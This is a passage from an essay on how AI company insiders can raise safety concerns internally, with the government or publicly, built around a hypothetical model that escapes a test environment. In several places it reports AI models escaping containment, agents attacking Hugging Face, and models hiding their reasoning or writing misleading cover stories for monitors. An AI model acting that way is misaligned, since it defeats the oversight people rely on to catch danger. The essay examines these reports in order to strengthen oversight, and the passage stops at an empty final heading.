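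OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and gives an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some types of cases, it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days later. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. In the running example, the researcher's managers have seen the results and made a decision, so Compliance could conclude that the process worked and close the matter without anyone independent judging the risk.

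The route to OpenAI's board is also less direct than it first appears. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, and it got full marks for having a channel for complaints about executives. But the recipients listed in its published policy include managers, Compliance, HR, Legal and the hotline, but no directors. Compliance decides whether to pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company but finds no appeal process and no direct path to that committee.

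Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned Kaplan. Kaplan is a co-founder, so reports went to a member of the company's leadership. But Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns. A researcher whose concern did not involve a breach of the framework would have to use one of those or the internal policy.

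For Google DeepMind and xAI, the best evidence is the companies' own survey answers, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind said that it covers credible safety concerns even if no policy has been broken, gives a final outcome within 90 days, and lets staff go to regulators if it misses its deadlines. The institute still gave it 2 out of 10 for feedback deadlines in 2026, and outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without the policy documents. xAI said that its policy covers only violations of law and sets no timelines. That policy would not help the researcher in the running example, whose company has not clearly broken any law.

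Meta keeps its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy internal, but told the institute it was developing a procedure for staff to report catastrophic risks, anonymously if they wished. All reports would ultimately reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The reporter could well be questioning a decision made by the Chief AI Officer. The institute thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute cited Microsoft, which it did not grade, as an example of openness about whistleblowing.

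### Whether staff know and trust the channels

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees. AIWI asks companies to publish the policy first and then evidence that it works, such as how many reports they receive and how many of the people who made them later leave. AIWI told Transformer, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025, and OpenAI expanded its own in January 2026.

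It is hard to say how much credit the campaign deserves, because OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived, and California had meanwhile passed a statute requiring large developers to offer an anonymous channel. Still, the new policy at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. No frontier developer regularly publishes results from its channel, so a new employee cannot tell whether the people who used it before are still at the company.

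AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many staff don't know or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey was poorly informed about the procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no percentages, and insiders who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be less trusting than their colleagues. In a newer survey, developed with Coventry University, AIWI asks staff at six companies what they know about the channels and what stops them from speaking up. The results should give a better picture if enough people answer.

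### The OpenAI board in 2023

Insiders at OpenAI took concerns to its board before any of these policies existed. In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear.

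Some of the material concerned safety procedures. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review by OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft. OpenAI's top lawyer told her he had said no such thing. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Murati, however, told staff in March 2024 that she had never approached the board about Altman, that directors had asked her for feedback, and that Altman already knew everything she told them.

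The directors dismissed Altman on November 17, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Murati and Sutskever signed it, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, which was within its discretion, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision, and that the board had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the firm's client was the board that had replaced Altman's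 critics, so outsiders have to take the summary largely on trust.

Defenders of internal disclosure can say the channel worked up to a point. Senior staff gave evidence to people with the power to act on it, no secrets reached competitors, and the directors acted within weeks. But the directors did not check enough of the evidence before acting. Sutskever admitted in testimony that he had relied on Murati for claims he had not verified with the people involved. The directors also never showed employees the evidence, and so could not persuade them. A board will struggle to sustain such a decision if staff and investors oppose it.

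### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on the OpenAI team that Jan Leike helped to lead. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo the year before, arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. He first showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to a couple of board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later. He said that going to the board angered the leadership, and that HR gave him a formal warning for it.

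OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. By his account, the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he considered sensitive. The company pointed to a line in it about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

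An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". The spokesperson disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with the breach the newspaper was reporting, and told the board about it, before he joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident that prompted him to act came after his memo, so either the accounts conflict or they concern different incidents.

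Neither side has published documents that would settle why he lost his job. He agrees that he sent a company document to outsiders, which many employers would punish. OpenAI's statement is about the dismissal and does not address his claim about the earlier warning. If HR did warn him for writing to directors, that would damage the case for internal disclosure more than the dismissal does, because he had done what this view recommends by showing the memo to the leadership first and keeping it inside the company.

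OpenAI introduced its anonymous hotline the same month. Its current policy forbids retaliation for safety concerns raised in good faith, which should cover a memo like his. But it also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so sharing the planning document would probably still get him into trouble.

### A company judging its own case

The main objection to telling the company first is that the people who decide whether a concern is serious enough to pause a training run are usually the ones who would have to answer for the delay, which costs money and lets rivals catch up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and zero for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk.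 Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

The Future of Life Institute found similar problems in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Even an accurate, prompt and well-argued internal report can therefore fail to reach anyone who is free to act on it.

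Internal reporting can be risky for the insider as well. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had reported internally first. But 75% of the people who won awards from the commission in 2021 had also reported internally first, and if most whistleblowers do, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, whatever the risk of each route. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, has a better argument when it points out that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and don't have to tell the government.

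Supporters of internal disclosure reply that outsiders can correct the company's bias without the insider going public. Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent firm regularly check whether a developer is following its own safety framework and report its detailed findings to the board. Employees sometimes tell such reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to such reviews. Each reviewer is another person who could leak or lose secrets, but companies can limit what reviewers see and record which files they open.

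In the running example, these reviews fall short because they check only compliance. If the managers followed a framework that lets them continue, the reviewer would find nothing wrong. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. The researcher needs an adequacy review, as well as directors who can order a pause and who hear from staff without management filtering the message. The objection is much weaker when a company has both, but most developers have not shown that they have either.

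The known cases don't settle whether insiders should tell the company first. AIWI compiled six cases with named whistleblowers and found that all of them had tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed every time. This suggests that outside pressure achieved what the internal reports had not. But a list of public cases leaves out problems that companies quietly fixed after an internal report, so it will always make internal channels look worse than they are.

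### What the researcher should do

On this view, the researcher in the running example should first talk to the engineers who ran the test and to colleagues who are not worried. If the researcher is still worried afterward, the next step is a short memo that separates fact from opinion and asks for something specific, such as a pause until someone outside the project has confirmed that the model can't get out again. The researcher should see an independent lawyer before sending the memo, because some federal protections cover only people who have also reported to a regulator.

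The researcher should send the memo to the safety team or Compliance and ask that it reach the board's safety committee by a stated date. Because training is continuing, that date should be days away, even though company policies allow one or three months. The researcher should leave the results on company systems and not show them to friends at other organisations for a second opinion, even with the sensitive parts removed.

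If the directors read the results, hear from someone independent of the project and explain why they accept the risk, the researcher should normally let the decision stand unless new evidence appears. If the deadline passes without an answer, or the managers keep the memo from the board, the researcher has given the company a chance to respond and can take the matter to an outside authority.

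## The case for telling one's own government in confidence

If the board sides with the managers, or never answers, the researcher in the running example needs to tell someone who can overrule the company. Government officials may be able to demand the test logs and order the company to withdraw a model, and unlike the company, they lose no sales by doing so. They can also keep the details of the escape from criminals and rival developers. If officials conclude that the managers were right, they can end the inquiry without publicity, and the company loses very little.

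*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, describes how officials once acted on a warning from outside. In 1937 a US company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and an American Medical Association laboratory found that the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration then sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug. More than 100 people died, but the agency recovered the remaining 234 gallons from around the country, which no doctor or laboratory could have done. An AI insider would be asking officials for something harder, because the doctors already had deaths to report and a chemist could test for the poison.

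Officials also have a better democratic claim than the managers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may be no better at estimating the risk, but they answer to politicians whom voters can remove.

### National loyalty

The argument from national loyalty is that citizens owe their first warning to the political community that protects them and can act. A researcher at a US developer relies on American courts, police and public institutions, as does the company. Fellow citizens who pay for those institutions can reasonably expect to hear of a danger among them before a foreign government does. The US government also has jurisdiction over the company, while officials in another country would usually have to ask Washington to act.

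Loyalty to one's nation is easier to defend than loyalty to an employer. A nation is a group of people, which is all Uys and Senekal require of an object of loyalty. Loyalty to a nation also requires, most obviously in wartime, the unrewarded sacrifice that Duska found missing from employment.

But loyalty to a country is different from loyalty to the administration in office. A researcher who distrusts the president can tell Congress instead. Loyalty is also only a reason to tell one's own government first, and doesn't justify leaving everyone else uninformed for good. A model that can reach outside computer systems can reach systems in other countries, whose citizens also deserve a warning.

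Researchers who are not US citizens have a harder choice, because the state that protects them at work is not their own. The practical argument still favours telling the US government, since it can act, but these researchers have more to fear from it. In June 2026 it ordered one developer to cut off foreign employees' access to two models, so a foreign researcher who reports a model could lose access to it as a result.

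### Proposals for confidential reporting

In LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold propose protecting any insider who believes in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Their example is a safety test showing that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone making biological weapons. Insiders would report to a designated government office or hotline. They suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security if the Trump administration kept some form of the Biden administration's reporting rules for developers. President Trump had rescinded the executive order behind those rules in January 2025, which weakens that reason for choosing the bureau.

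Bullock and Arnold also propose that the law cover contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, and that no contract be able to waive its protection. They suggest that if companies feared for their trade secrets, lawmakers could protect only those who report to the secure office. They take that fear seriously because, if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees, and a published report could help a foreign power copy a dangerous capability.

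California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appointed a working group on frontier AI after he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risks where no law has been broken, but its draft seemed to cover only reports of conduct that violates a company's own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025) objected in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a company could then shield itself from reports by having weak policies or none. The researcher in the running example might get no protection, because the managers may have followed company policy exactly.

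Bullock and Arnold asked the working group to recommend a secure state hotline or office. Companies would know that officials were handling their secrets carefully, and whistleblowers would have more assurance that someone would use what they risked their careers to report. They were as concerned about what happens after a report arrives, because they expect that nobody will have clear responsibility for processing it or passing it to decision-makers unless the state plans ahead. The working group put more weight on telling the public, partly because governments have limited resources and outsiders are often first to notice harm.

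Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that companies themselves report. Developers would tell only the government about current and planned training runs, including a model's design and training methods. They would report test results, accidents, near misses and safety measures to the government, independent experts and other developers, but only developers that contribute reports would receive them. Government offices would learn which developer had sent each report, while other recipients could get an anonymous version. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending some information only to the relevant agencies, such as reports about biological risks to biosecurity specialists.

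In the running example, this system would require the company to report the escape. If the company did not, the researcher could point to a missing report, which officials can check. That would be much easier than arguing with managers about how dangerous the model is. This works best when reporting is compulsory, but Kolt and colleagues present a voluntary scheme as well as a regulatory one. They also warn that companies may test less rigorously if the law makes them disclose the results. At a later panel on AI agents that had escaped containment, LawAI reported, Arnold called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious incidents, because voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

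### The US government as a recipient in 2026

Kolt and colleagues say an office needs secure systems, technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, and independence before it can handle such reports. The US government now has a fair amount of technical competence. The Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviews advanced models.

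On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for access to new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or create a channel for individual employees, so in the running example the managers would decide whether officials saw the model.

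Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls, which are rules on what technology foreigners may receive. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply.

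The order reportedly followed a private warning. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, Amazon had given the administration a report on a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and the White House worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on June 30 (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

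The episode partly supports telling the government, because officials took a model offline against its developer's wishes within days of its launch, which no other recipient could have done. But Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world, and a single researcher can't expect the same attention. It is also unclear whether the officials made a good decision. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the flaw, and by its account the department's letter gave no details, so outsiders can't check either side's version. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost both models for more than two weeks over something other models could already do.

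An order of this kind might not help much in the running example either. It would keep foreign staff away from the model, which could slow the work, but American staff could go on training it.

In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it got approval for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. But Just Security, a legal website, points out that the June order relies on no statute that would allow compulsory licensing, and it expects courts to block any attempt to impose licensing without one. The government's power over a release therefore depends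 heavily on export controls and on companies' wish to avoid them.

Officials finished the White House's AI framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Only participating companies were to receive the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices for the documents (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). The 132 pages the government released in September revealed very little, judging by *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November, the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration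 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the public doesn't know which models the framework covers. Because of this secrecy, the researcher may be unable to find out whether officials have already examined the model, or what the company told them about the escape.

An insider has to choose among offices that Congress and presidents set up for other purposes:

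| Office | What it could do with a warning | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Test the model and judge the evidence | Needs the developer's cooperation |
| Commerce Department leadership | Restrict foreign access through export controls | May not stop training by US staff |
| NSA | Assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Works largely in secret; developers choose whether to give access |
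| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Tell civilian federal agencies to protect their systems | The June order gives it no control over developers |
| Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Coordinate repair of the software flaw the model used | Handles software flaws, not decisions about training |
| Justice Department | Investigate and prosecute illegal access to computers | Needs evidence of a crime |
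| Congressional committees | Demand documents, hold hearings and propose laws | Cannot order a company to stop training |

State agencies are another option, especially in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. They matter most when an insider doubts that federal officials are independent.

### A government with its own interest in the model

The hardest requirement for the US government to meet is independence. The June order names "global AI dominance" among its aims. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI for national security, which Trump issued three days after signing the order. The memorandum directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". A model that can escape a closed network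 may also be good at breaking into one, so an intelligence official who reads the researcher's report may want to use the model as much as contain it.

Officials may also favour some companies over others. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate but thinks this history gives the public little reason to trust the administration. Officials might use an insider's modest warning as a pretext to act against a company they are in dispute with, or ignore a serious warning about one they favour.

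Defenders of confidential reporting can reply that even a government in a race has reasons to want the truth. The same memorandum requires the AI systems national security agencies use to be reliable and controllable, and a model that leaves its test environment is neither. This is a good reason to expect officials to read the report, but a weaker reason to expect them to stop the training, since they could decide to fix the flaw and carry on, as the managers did.

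Officials might also classify what they learn. They could test the model, confirm the danger and never tell the researcher. If they shared classified results, the researcher would hold a state secret as well as a company one, and would face the stronger presumption against disclosure that Delmas describes. The administration seems to be moving towards secrecy in general. It told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

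The right staff would be more likely to read a warning about some dangers than others. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The running example fits the newer priority because the model broke into another system. A researcher worried that a model deceives its testers would have more trouble finding an office that considers this its job. The service also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the new clearinghouse, and that storing sensitive model details on federal systems could attract hackers.

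The best answer to most of these objections is to tell more than one office. A single agency can bury a warning, but this is much harder when a congressional committee has the same document and can ask what the agency did about it. Several senators have written to the administration to ask for information about the framework. Committees include members of both parties, at least some of whom have no reason to protect the administration. Telling more than one office also restores the democratic argument for going to the government. Secrecy weakens that argument because voters can't judge how officials handled a warning that nobody else knows about.

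Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and legislators' staff usually have less experience handling technical secrets than the NSA does. Kolt and colleagues' idea of giving different offices different information can reduce this risk. An insider can send several offices the same account of what happened but tell only one of them the method of escape.

Congress could eventually give the government the power to restrict dangerous models through an open process. The Center for American Progress wants the executive branch to have a clear, temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Insiders would have much better reason to trust such a process than the present one, and companies would have less reason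 to call its decisions arbitrary.

### Applying this view to the running example

On this view, the researcher should give the board a few days to respond and then go to the government, or go at once if the model could escape again before the board meets. The researcher should first ask a lawyer which recipients they can tell with legal protection, and a researcher on a work visa should also see an immigration lawyer.

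The researcher should then send the same short report on the same day to CAISI, which has people who can understand it, and to both parties' staff on a congressional committee that oversees the Commerce Department. The report should give the date of the test, the outside system the model reached, the managers' decision and, as far as the researcher knows, whether the gap is still open. It should make a limited request, such as an independent test before training continues. The researcher should explain the method of escape only to CAISI, and only over a secure channel it provides.

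The researcher usually doesn't need to copy the logs. If the researcher names the files and says who holds them, the committee can demand them, and the company will find it hard to deny that they exist. Presenting the case as a warning about China would be misleading unless the evidence involves China. The researcher may be tempted to do so because officials acted so quickly on that worry in June, but officials who discovered the misrepresentation would have a reason to dismiss the rest of the report.

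If officials ask for a secrecy agreement before they will discuss the case, the researcher should have the lawyer read it first. Signing could make it illegal to tell anyone else what the officials say, even if they take no action.

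## The case for telling the public

If officials classify the researcher's report or do nothing with it, the people exposed to the danger won't know about it. A model that escapes again could harm a hospital, a bank or anyone else with a computer on the internet, and none of them agreed to the risk. They have a claim to know, because they can't protect themselves from a danger they have never heard of, or vote against the officials who tolerate it. In the running example, the model has already reached somebody's computer system, and the owner, who may not have noticed, has an especially clear claim to know.

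Officials also often act only under public pressure. Thomas Drake's complaints through official channels did not end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress ended it in 2015, two years after Snowden gave documents to the press. An official can set aside a confidential warning without anyone asking why, but once a newspaper has printed it, nobody can ignore it unnoticed, and legislators who would never have seen the original report have to take a position on it.

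### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter that Kokotajlo and twelve others published on June 4, 2024 conditionally defends public disclosure. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in AI, endorsed the letter.

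Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI companies have only weak obligations to tell governments what they know about risks and none to tell anyone else, and that ordinary whistleblower protection doesn't fill the gap. They ask companies to accept four principles, which in shortened form are these:

1. The company will not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
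2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third principle covers public warnings, and the fourth covers whistleblowing. Hilton and colleagues accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they want staff to remain free to go public. This gives companies a reason to build good channels. It also means many insiders could still go public today, because few channels meet the letter's standard. At OpenAI, for example, the Compliance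 team decides which safety concerns reach the board's safety committee.

The letter doesn't define when a process has "failed". Suppose the board in the running example reads the results, hears both sides and backs the managers. If losing the argument counts as failure, any dissenter who loses may publish, but if failure means being denied a fair hearing, the researcher should stay quiet. The second reading fits better with the letter's emphasis on adequate process, but it leaves the public uninformed whenever a conscientious board makes a bad decision.

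### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The public warning that has reached the most people contained almost no confidential information. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data), resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives".

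Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He also wrote that executives expressed fear in private while sounding sensible in the press, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

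Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He thought Anthropic's safety work was inadequate for the pressure the company was under, but he did not accuse the company of any particular act. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he also did not call the safety work fake.

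Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). Jan Leike's resignation in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million. paddo thinks the replies made the difference. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

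Executives soon joined in. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which competes with both companies, also said that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon called Amodei's essay "a substantial step" in an interview for ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

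paddo was less impressed. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and his plan left Anthropic to choose its own pace, whereas Coxon had objected to private companies making such decisions at all. It is also hard to know how much Coxon's posts changed. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without permission. Coxon himself put the response down to "the moment being ripe".

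### The New York City hearing

On October 5 the New York City Council heard from Coxon and two other former researchers. Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Each combined claims of fact with judgements:

| Witness | Claim of fact | Judgement |
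|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI writes most of the code at the companies, and staff no longer check it very carefully | Loss of control is more likely than not, and could end in human extinction |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI took days to find out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Developers are poor at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse |
| Turner | Google signed a Pentagon deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing the 25 pages of terms and oversight measures he had proposed | The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three |

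Turner's claim is the easiest to check, because the pages exist and the contract has a date, but it concerns how Google made a decision, not how dangerous a model is. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he was not an inside witness to an incident in 2026. Coxon's claim about unchecked code matters most for safety. He put it loosely, but a legislator could ask each company what share of its code a person reviews.

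Four companies also sent staff. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know the figure and said that 1%, 10% and 20% were all unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". But Dwyer told the council that developers should not train a model without an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. Such testimony can make a later insider's job easier. If the running example happened at OpenAI, the researcher could now compare the test results with the standard Dwyer stated publicly.

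The council was considering ten bills, including one that would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay. Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially, according to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. But a city has limited power over companies based in California. SpaceXAI responded to its subpoena but sent nobody to the hearing, and Menin planned to go to court over it.

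### Robinson's essay and the November report

David Robinson knew OpenAI's safety procedures much better than Coxon did. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He quit after three and a half years at the company and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3.

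Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

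The facts in this argument were already public. OpenAI itself calls the method "iterative deployment", and the Hugging Face attack was widely known. Robinson added the judgement that the company was not careful enough, which deserves some weight because Robinson oversaw its safety reports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. That same week it had shelved the launch of a model that failed its safety tests, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. That decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so holding back a release would not have prevented it.

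Insiders disclosed more in November, when Mills (2026) published *AI employees sound alarm*, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These claims could be checked against company records. The sources also described employees' opinions. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the models safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the problems were fixable. Employees also feared that executives would put profits first.

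This was whistleblowing, because the sources revealed non-public test results. But they gave very little detail, and readers can't tell how many of them saw the tests rather than only hearing about them. Two dozen people are less likely than one to have misread the same result. But a reporter looking for worried employees will find some at any company, so the number doesn't show what most staff think. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted part of the case, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

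### What publicity proves and what it can achieve

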